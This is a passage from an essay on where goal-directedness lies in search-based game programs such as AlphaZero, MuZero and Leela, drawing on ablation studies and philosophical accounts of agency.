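| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Leela-CF, value one ply ahead | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Older network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Older network, value one ply ahead | 2168 | 92.5% |

For comparison, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, which also evaluates every legal move, is rated 2299 on this scale. So Leela-CF's policy network has a higher rating using one forward pass per move.

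These ratings don't measure how much the tree search adds, because the full engine didn't play in the same tournament. But the full engine is clearly far stronger. Leela with Chessformer networks has won several computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

A second set of games shows that the stronger network keeps a smaller lead when both networks use search. Without search, Leela-CF's policy leads the older network's policy by 278 rating points, an expected score of 83%. When the team put each network into the full engine with equal thinking time, the lead shrank to between 105 and 112 points, or about 65%. About half of those games were draws, which holds down a rating lead, but some of the narrowing probably comes from the search correcting the weaker network's mistakes. The lead stayed almost the same when the engines had four times as long to think.

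### Search in training and search in play

The most thorough study of what search contributes is still by Hamrick and colleagues, whose experiments on training targets came up earlier. During training, MuZero's search supplies the move probabilities that the policy network learns to copy and chooses the actions that produce new experience. After training, it chooses actions during testing. The team switched these three uses of search on and off separately in eight tasks.

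The medians given earlier, 46.7% with one-step targets and 68.5% with targets from a deep search, come from versions that used search for nothing else. A version that combined one-step targets with a deep search for choosing the training actions reached 66.7%. With both jobs in training but no search in the test, the median was 90.3%. The medians hide large differences between the tasks:

| Task | Deep search for targets only | Deep search for training actions only | Both, but no search in the test |
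|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

An untrained player scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. In Cheetah a simulated body has to run, and in Humanoid one has to stand up. Hero is an Atari game about rescuing miners, and Minipacman is a small version of Ms. Pacman with changing mazes.

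Only two tasks in the test depend heavily on search. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum and balance it, and its reward falls from 620 to 203 without search. In Go, MuZero won 72% of games with search and 40% without against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program. That is a difference of about 234 Elo points, on a small board and with only 150 simulations per move. Part of these drops may come from random action selection rather than the loss of planning, because the agents without search sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw policy always played its top move.

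In the other six tasks, searching during the test adds at most 13 points, and in Hero it adds nothing. When trained players used up to 625 simulations per action, at least twelve times as many as in training, their median reward on every task but Go was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Small errors in the learned model probably add up over longer imagined sequences.

This fits amortized planning well. By the end of training, the weights already provide most of the benefit of search in these tasks, though what they have learned may not be very elaborate. Training with a search only two steps deep produced a reasonably good policy network even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require much reasoning, which limits what we can infer about a network from a good score without search.

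The two zeros in the table show cases where one use of search failed without the other. Using search to pick the training actions didn't help in Sokoban when the policy network learned from one-step targets, and deep targets didn't help in Acrobot when the policy network picked the training actions. The Acrobot failure was partly due to the learned model, since the same version earned some reward once the team also trained the model to reconstruct its observations. This extra training otherwise made little difference, so MuZero's unusual hidden states don't explain the overall pattern.

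Eight tasks is a small sample, and later results are less uniform. He and colleagues studied MuZero's learned model on three tasks, two of them simple control problems like Acrobot. In all three, search with both networks clearly beat the policy network alone.

### Keeping the search and removing the policy

Hamrick and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which kept a search but removed the policy network's guidance. They replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy network's priors and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. It backs up the highest value it has found instead of an average, then picks the action with the highest value.

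The trained players did much worse with any amount of this search than with none. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator didn't help, so the model's errors can't have been the cause. The value network was the only learned part still in use with the simulator.

The failure is easy to follow in Sokoban, where the player has five actions. A breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once, uses the value network to rate the resulting positions, and picks the action that leads to the highest-rated one. This is the one-ply player from the earlier section on the value network, and it does far worse than the raw policy.

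Hamrick's team traces the problem to training. The value network learns from positions the player reached, and the player rarely took actions to which the policy gave low probabilities, so the network's ratings are least reliable after those actions. Breadth-first search tries all of them, and picking the highest-rated action favours whichever one the network overrates most. MuZero's normal search largely avoids this because the priors keep it close to positions like those seen in training.

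In chess, though, *Chessformer* puts the one-ply player ahead of the raw policy, by 92 points for Leela-CF and 72 for the older network. A likely reason for the contrast is that a single action matters more in chess. In Sokoban, MuZero discounts rewards by 1% per step, so stepping away from a box and back lowers the value of a position by only about 2%. A larger error in the value estimate is enough to make the wasted step look best, and the player can make the same mistake on the next step. A bad chess move often turns a win into a loss, and even a rough value network can detect that difference. The chess networks also learned from an enormous number of games, and Leela-CF's player looked only one ply ahead, while the breadth-first searches went deeper when they had more simulations.

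So the value network can guide the choice of action adequately without the policy network, but only where its errors are small compared with the differences in value between actions, and the hand-written search does not ensure that they are.

### Mazes the player has never seen

If the networks only made the search faster, a search with a perfect simulator should be able to make up for their poor guidance in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues tested something close to this in Minipacman by training players on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then putting them in new ones. Some of the new mazes were made by the same random procedure, and others were laid out by hand to resemble the original arcade game.

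With the learned model, search improved the scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per action, but beyond that they dropped sharply. With the simulator, search helped more, especially for players that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below those of a player trained directly on such mazes, and at 3,125 simulations they began to fall.

A fall in performance with more simulations is hard to reconcile with the view that the network is a cache. However, the theory behind that view guarantees the right answer only in the limit, and 3,125 simulations of a long video game are far from it. Within that range, a larger search mostly added positions that the networks had never learned to judge, and the search averaged the networks' mistakes into its choice of action.

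These players aimed to collect points and avoid ghosts in every maze, and their search used the right rules. But they lacked good estimates for the new layouts, so their poor scores are better evidence that they lacked skill than that they lacked a goal.

### Which part matters most in four-in-a-row

Switching off a component shows only what happens without it. In *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (2022), Zheng and colleagues instead followed AlphaZero programs as they learned four-in-a-row, a board game psychologists use to study human planning. They measured the quality of the value and policy networks and the depth of the search, and estimated how much each of the three contributes to playing strength.

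The policy network, the value network and the search depth all contribute, but the policy network contributes most. The value network and the search depth improve during learning, much as evaluation and search depth improve in people who practise the game. Depth matters less late in training than earlier.

The study also found that the search gets deeper because the policy network comes to concentrate its probability on fewer moves. Suppose a search has 100 simulations. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over ten moves in every position, covering two plies takes 10 + 100 = 110 simulations, so the search doesn't quite get that far. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over two moves, covering five plies takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 simulations, and the search gets most of the way through a sixth. The policy network largely determines how far ahead the search looks in this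 example, since the code and the budget are identical in both cases.

Part of the gain from searching deeper comes from the policy network, so crediting all of it to the search would overstate the search's contribution. This makes it hard to divide the credit for winning between the search and the networks.

A program that plays strongly with search can still miss available wins. In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained programs for the same game, and the best eight versions were on average 90 Elo stronger than the best human player tested. The programs failed to find the win in 45% of 92 puzzles in which the player to move can force one within five moves. In some cases they blocked the opponent instead of building their own threats.

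Another abstract of the same study reports a failure rate of 93%, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but its direction is clear and resembles the preference for safe moves in Leela's late layers. Both abstracts report that the programs solved more puzzles (13% more in one abstract, 15% in the other) after the team added features from a model of human play to the policy and value outputs. The programs' normal aim hadn't changed, which suggests that at least some of the failures came from not recognising useful patterns.

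### Less skill or weaker pursuit

Everitt and colleagues' measure, which divides a player's performance by the performance its capabilities allow, should separate the two explanations. The scores in the table of MuZero's eight tasks are also ratios, but they divide by the full system's performance instead.

The raw policy's goal-directedness has to be measured against what it could achieve with its own capabilities, which don't include running 50 simulations. The median of 90.3% and the Acrobot score therefore can't be read as goal-directedness of 0.90 and 0.33. Full MuZero isn't a true ceiling anyway, since no player can perform better than its capabilities allow and two of the versions without search in the test scored more than 104.

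Leela-CF offers a more reasonable ceiling, because its value network shares most of its layers with its policy network. Suppose the one-ply value player shows what the network is capable of, and random play scores roughly zero. The ratings then give expected scores against any opponent, and dividing them gives the raw policy's goal-directedness:

| Opponent's rating | Raw policy's expected score | Value player's expected score | Goal-directedness |
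|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 96.5% | 97.9% | 0.99 |
| 2299 | 60.6% | 72.3% | 0.84 |
| 2900 | 4.6% | 7.6% | 0.61 |

The ratio drops from 0.99 to 0.61 because the opponents are stronger, not because the network is less directed at winning, since the network is the same in every row. Both players beat a weak opponent in almost every game, so the difference in their skill shows more clearly against a strong one. On the puzzles, the same calculation gives 93.5 / 97.2, or 0.96. The ratio is therefore meaningful only if the opponents or positions are specified.

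Even this ceiling overstates the raw policy's capabilities, because the value player needs a forward pass for every legal move. It is harder to find out what a single pass could achieve. Researchers following Everitt's approach would first use the activations from that one pass to measure the separate skills that a move requires, such as predicting the opponent's reply or judging whether the resulting position is won. They would have to do this for many positions and several candidate moves in each. They would then simulate a player that makes errors of the same size but always chooses the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. If the raw policy scored well below this simulated player, it would be failing to use information present in its activations.

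Probes can pick up information that the network never uses, so the simulated player might be too strong. The researchers would also need to edit the activations to confirm that the information can affect the move.

A simpler experiment would hold the required skill fixed and vary how much the game's result depends on it. For example, it could test a three-ply tactic that wins a rook in two sets of positions. In the first set, the player is already a queen ahead and wins with almost any sensible move. In the second, the tactic is the only way to avoid losing. If the positions look alike in the area where the tactic happens, finding it takes roughly the same skill in both sets. A player that aims to win should find the tactic more reliably in the second set, while a player that has learned to take rooks should do equally well in both.

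### What winning and losing can prove

The strength figures could support two opposite conclusions. One is that the raw policy still has the goal, because it still wins. AlphaGo Zero's raw policy plays about as well as a program that beat a professional, and MuZero scores as well in the Atari game Hero without search as with it. We can predict much of this play by assuming that the player wants to win or score points, and on Dennett's view that is already a good reason to attribute the goal.

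Playing well without search isn't enough to make the policy network goal-directed under any definition that requires more than good results. A perfect lookup table would win even more often. The network learned to copy searches for winning moves. In positions like those it trained on, a player that copies such searches and a player that aims at winning choose mostly the same moves, so good results there are expected either way.

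Even when the program gets much weaker without search, that doesn't show that the goal was in the search. The loss ranges from nothing in Hero, where MuZero rescues miners, to two thirds in Acrobot, where it balances a pendulum, although the same algorithm plays both. If a loss of strength measured a loss of purpose, MuZero's goal would be in its networks in Hero and mostly in its search in Acrobot. It is much more natural to say that Acrobot takes precise planning, which one forward pass doesn't supply. People also play worse chess when they have one minute for the game instead of two hours, though they want to win just as much.

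The breadth-first experiment further undermines the conclusion. Removing the policy network but keeping a search did more damage than removing the search but keeping the policy network, so by the same reasoning the goal would have to be in the policy network.

Both inferences fail because none of these experiments changes the payoffs. A part such as a legal-move generator can be indispensable for winning without affecting whether the program tries to win or to lose. To find out which part sets the aim, an experimenter has to change the payoffs and see which player pursues the new aim.

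Hero would be a good game for trying this, because the players with and without search are equally strong. The experimenter could flip the sign of the rewards and values that the search receives, as in the earlier chess example. The raw policy would keep rescuing miners, while the searching player would favour actions with low predicted scores. If the two players behaved differently in this way, a difference in strength could not explain it.

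## The argument that the whole system is the agent

MuZero plays some games much worse without its search, and worse still with a search that ignores the policy network. One response is to attribute the goal to the whole program. The networks only output numbers, and the search has little to compare without them, so only the two together choose moves. This argument assumes that whatever chooses the moves has the goal.

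This version of the argument shows that the parts rely on each other when the program runs normally, but it doesn't show that neither could have a goal alone. The raw policy and the value network each need one extra line of code to play a decent game. A better argument would identify something that having a goal requires and that the whole system has but its parts lack.

### What "policy" refers to

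Some of the disagreement is about the word "agent". In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, Turner objects to calling every system trained by reinforcement learning an agent. Turner wants to find out which kinds of training produce agents, and calling them all agents presupposes the answer, so Turner recommends the neutral word "policy" instead.

A reader of the post asked whether AlphaZero's whole function from board to move would then be a policy. The reader found this confusing because a tree search stands between the input and the output, and the policy network is only one part of the search. A second reader replied that a policy is any way of acting that depends on the situation, with or without foresight. On this usage, AlphaZero's networks and search together form one policy, and the network playing without search is another. The second reader quoted the standard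 textbook by Sutton and Barto, in which a policy can be a simple lookup table or "may involve extensive computation such as a search process", but admitted that the AlphaZero paper doesn't seem to use the word this way.

Sutton and Barto's definition of "policy" gives us a useful name for whatever produces the moves. But we can't conclude from this definition whether a policy has a goal, since a lookup table is a policy too.

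### An actor and a critic

Kenton and colleagues define agents causally, as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change. They apply this definition to an actor-critic program, in which the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. That action leads to a new state, which determines the actual reward.

Suppose there are two actions. The first leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7; otherwise they lead to state 0. State 1 pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and state 0 with probability 0.1. A good critic then predicts:

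first action: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

second action: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor takes the second action. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic learns new predictions of 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first action.

Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents here, the critic and the actor. The critic's objective is to predict the reward accurately, and the actor's is to get a high prediction. The actor doesn't respond to the swap directly, and would keep taking the second action if the critic's predictions didn't change. So neither part has reward as its objective, although the program as a whole clearly seems to pursue it.

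Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. It contains one agent, which aims at reward. They considered this description equally accurate but did not prove it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplied the proof. Under its definition, a coarse description is valid if it predicts the same outcomes as the detailed one whenever an experimenter changes something that both describe. In the example, an agent that maximises reward would also take the second action before the swap and the first action after it.

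They also proved that if the parts of a supposed agent follow fixed rules, which never respond to changes elsewhere, the whole is an agent only in a trivial sense, because anything can be said to maximise a quantity that never changes. The proof assumes that the coarse description keeps all the information the agent acts on. Freezing the critic before the swap shows the problem with fixed rules. The program then keeps taking the second action and earns 0.34 on average instead of 0.74, so "it maximises reward" no longer predicts what it does.

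### Three objectives during training

The same method would presumably find three agents in AlphaZero during training. The value network is much like the critic, as its objective is to predict results accurately. The policy network's objective is to match the proportion of visits the search gives each move. The search, like the actor, favours moves with high values, which it gets from the value network or from finished games. If someone changed what counts as a win, the value network would learn new forecasts, the search would choose different moves, and the policy network would learn to copy them. A coarse description with only the position, the move and the result would contain one agent that aims to win.

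This description is only approximate, because AlphaZero doesn't always find the best move. The parts can also get stuck at a worse outcome than they could reach together. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each get 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both are at A, neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick B, so two parts with the same goal don't automatically add up to one agent.

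Something similar could happen in AlphaZero. In an earlier example, a search of 800 simulations never tried a winning move because the move's prior was only 0.001. If that happened in training, the policy network would learn to keep the prior near zero. Each part would respond correctly to the other, but the program would keep missing the win. The random noise that AlphaZero adds to its priors in training makes this less likely.

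The networks are frozen once training ends. AlphaZero's search can still respond to an edited simulator, but MuZero has no simulator to edit, so all its parts are fixed. The second proof therefore implies that MuZero is an agent in this sense only when its training process is included.

### What philosophers count as the agent

Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, follow Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires wherever this helps to predict behaviour. They attribute to AlphaZero as a whole the desire to arrange the pieces on a chessboard into a winning position. This desire can give rise to narrower ones, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but all of them concern the board. Jebari and Lundborg call such a desire unproductive. A rabbit's hunger is much more productive, because it can guide the rabbit in many different situations.

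Jebari and Lundborg argue that AlphaZero doesn't want to win chess matches, because if it did, it would try to persuade people to play against it. This isn't convincing, because AlphaZero receives information only about the board and can only output moves. It couldn't recruit an opponent, so a broader desire to win matches wouldn't show in its behavior even if it had one.

Their distinction between beliefs and desires is more helpful. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like a destination. Learning about the world improves the map but doesn't supply a destination. Training changes the value network's forecasts but not the rule that a win counts as +1, so the value network seems more like a map, and the hand-written scoring seems to be the source of the destination. Even if the desire is attributed to the whole program, we can still ask which part it came from.

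Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on AI and agency, gives the better argument for treating the whole system as the agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) points out that a heart has a function and can perform it badly, but has no goal. On Butlin's account, a system has a goal if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to later. A program that learns to play an Atari game from the score therefore has a goal. An image classifier doesn't, because training gives it the right label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin assigns goals to whole systems because it is the whole system that interacts with an environment over a series of outputs.

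None of AlphaZero's parts seems to meet this standard. The tree search plans but doesn't learn, and Butlin denies that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is enough. The networks learn, but training gives them a target for every position, much as it gives the classifier a label. Only the complete cycle of searching, playing and training selects moves for their later results, so the whole has a property that its parts lack, as the argument requires.

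This account has the awkward consequence that two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have a goal. Butlin holds that a network trained to copy an agent lacks the right history to be an agent itself, however good the copy. A program that does have the right history remains an agent after it stops learning, which is the opposite of what Kenton and colleagues conclude. So the chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations would have no goal, while AlphaZero's raw policy arguably would, because it helped play the games it learned from. Butlin doesn't offer the account as a way to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, and it is better at explaining where a goal came from than at predicting what a program will do next.

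Search still matters on this approach. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward with a model can act for reasons. On that view, adding a tree search gives an existing agent a richer kind of agency.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model what its possible actions would lead to. AlphaZero has this ability because of its hand-written simulator, and MuZero because of its learned model. The two programs as wholes are alike in this respect, but different parts are responsible for the ability.

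### One simulation and 800

AlphaZero uses the same network and code whether it runs one simulation or 800, so it is more naturally described as one agent with more or less time to search. In the earlier example of a winning sacrifice, it would play a quiet move after one simulation and the sacrifice after 800. Counting these as two agents just because they play different moves would be strange. The move changes at about 112 simulations, so searches of 111 and 113 would then be different agents too.

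The program does change in kind, however, when it runs only one simulation. That simulation tries the move with the highest prior, and the engine plays that move because it is the only one with a visit, so the returned value can't affect the choice. If someone flipped the sign of every value, the program with one simulation would play as before, while the program with 800 would head for bad positions. Values can begin to matter at the second simulation, which in the example would go to the sacrifice if the first had returned less than −0.58.

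The whole-system view therefore has to specify how the parts are connected as well as which parts are present. With one simulation per move, AlphaZero still has its value network and its search, but they are not connected in a way that lets predicted results affect the move.

### One search with two networks

Leela's users can load different networks into the same engine. If two networks both learned ordinary chess, the resulting players have the same aim but differ in skill and style. A network that learned the reversed game, in which giving checkmate loses, would produce a player with a different aim.

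Suppose the engine gives every move the same prior, so that only the values guide it, and the end of the game is out of reach. The search can favour either high or low values. This gives four players, whose aims in terms of ordinary chess are roughly:

| What the value network learned to predict | Search favours high values | Search favours low values |
|---|---|---|
| Results of ordinary chess | win | lose |
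| Results of the reversed game | lose | win |

Flipping the sign of the network's value estimates reverses the system's aim, and so does making the search prefer low-value moves to high-value ones. Making both changes restores the original aim, so neither the network nor the search determines the aim alone.

A value estimate of +0.9 counts for or against a move only if some part of the program uses it that way, which is a strong reason to regard the whole system as the agent.

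### When a learned part decides how long to search

In AlphaZero, a person sets the number of simulations. Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network, the gating policy, to choose this number from moment to moment. They tested it in games where thinking takes time, such as a version of Pac-Man in which the ghosts keep moving while the program plans.

The planner combines a tree search with an AlphaZero-style network whose weights stay fixed. The gating policy receives the state of the game, some of the planner network's internal activations and its value estimate. In Pac-Man, it then picks a planning time of one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. If it picks four, the search runs 128 simulations while the raw policy chooses the actions for the first three frames. The search takes these actions into account, so it plans for the state the game will be in when its own action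 is played on the fourth frame.

The gating policy used the game's rewards to learn which planning times work best. In all five games tested, it did better than any fixed planning time.

This reverses the usual picture of a search that calls a network, since here a network controls how much the search is used. The search therefore looks more like a tool. The gating policy by itself seems to meet Butlin's condition for having a goal, because it learned to choose planning times based on their later effects on reward.

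But the gating policy decides only how long to search, not what to search for. Suppose someone retrained it alone, with a reward for being caught by ghosts. It could pick the planning times that led to the worst escape attempts, but the planner would still be searching for ways to escape.

The case also challenges the claim that only networks and search together choose actions, because with a planning time of four frames, the raw policy chooses three out of every four actions. A defender of the whole-system view can answer that the agent is whatever produces the entire sequence of actions. Muppidi and colleagues use the word "agent" in much this way, for a procedure that runs in time and emits an action at each frame. This answer seems reasonable, but it means that a part may sometimes act alone without being a separate agent.

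### Which part to change

The objection to calling the whole system the agent is that this doesn't explain how to give the program a different goal. An engineer who wants Leela to avoid draws may find it useless to hear that the whole system has the goal. It would help the engineer to know that the search has a draw score and where to find it.

This complaint is fair against anyone who stops there, but it doesn't show that the goal belongs to the part an engineer would edit. In the table of four players, editing either the search or the value network reverses the goal, and editing both restores it. If a goal belonged to any part that could be edited to reverse it, this goal would belong to both the search and the value network.

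The whole-system view can also explain why an edit works or fails. The draw score works only because Leela's newer networks predict draws separately. Early networks gave a single value, so the search couldn't have distinguished a likely draw from an even chance of winning and losing. An engineer has to know how the parts work together to predict what an edit will do, so naming one part isn't enough.

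### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

The other objection is that people can draw the boundary of "the whole" wherever it suits them. The whole could include the training process, the engineers who designed the system, or only the code that runs during a game. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables a model includes. If the true objective is missing from the model, their method instead labels the variables that directly affect that objective as objectives. A model of AlphaZero that left out the result of the game could make high predicted values look like the program's final goal. Some of the dispute between Turner and the commenter who called the network a cache may come from differences in what each of them includes.

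Self-play makes the boundary even harder to draw. The same network and search choose moves for both White and Black, which have opposite objectives. Kenton and colleagues propose that decisions belong to the same agent when they serve the same objective. By that criterion, the program contains two agents during self-play, so "the whole system" has to mean the program playing for one side.

Even so, treating a whole system as one agent doesn't always predict what it does, and whether it does can depend on how the parts' choices are combined. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose citizens, 1,000 in total, voted on how much their country would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether treating each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. Compared with a baseline that ignored the changes, the prediction error was 88.6% lower when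 the median vote decided, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided, though chance alone makes the outcome of a random choice hard to predict.

The same test applies to the boundary of AlphaZero. Suppose a tournament's organisers decide that giving checkmate loses, and nobody edits AlphaZero's simulator. If the simulator counts as part of the player, the player fails to respond to the new rule. If it counts as part of the surroundings, an engineer can change the rule there, and the player responds whenever its search reaches a checkmate. Predicting how AlphaZero will do in the tournament requires the first description, while working out what its search can adapt to requires the second.
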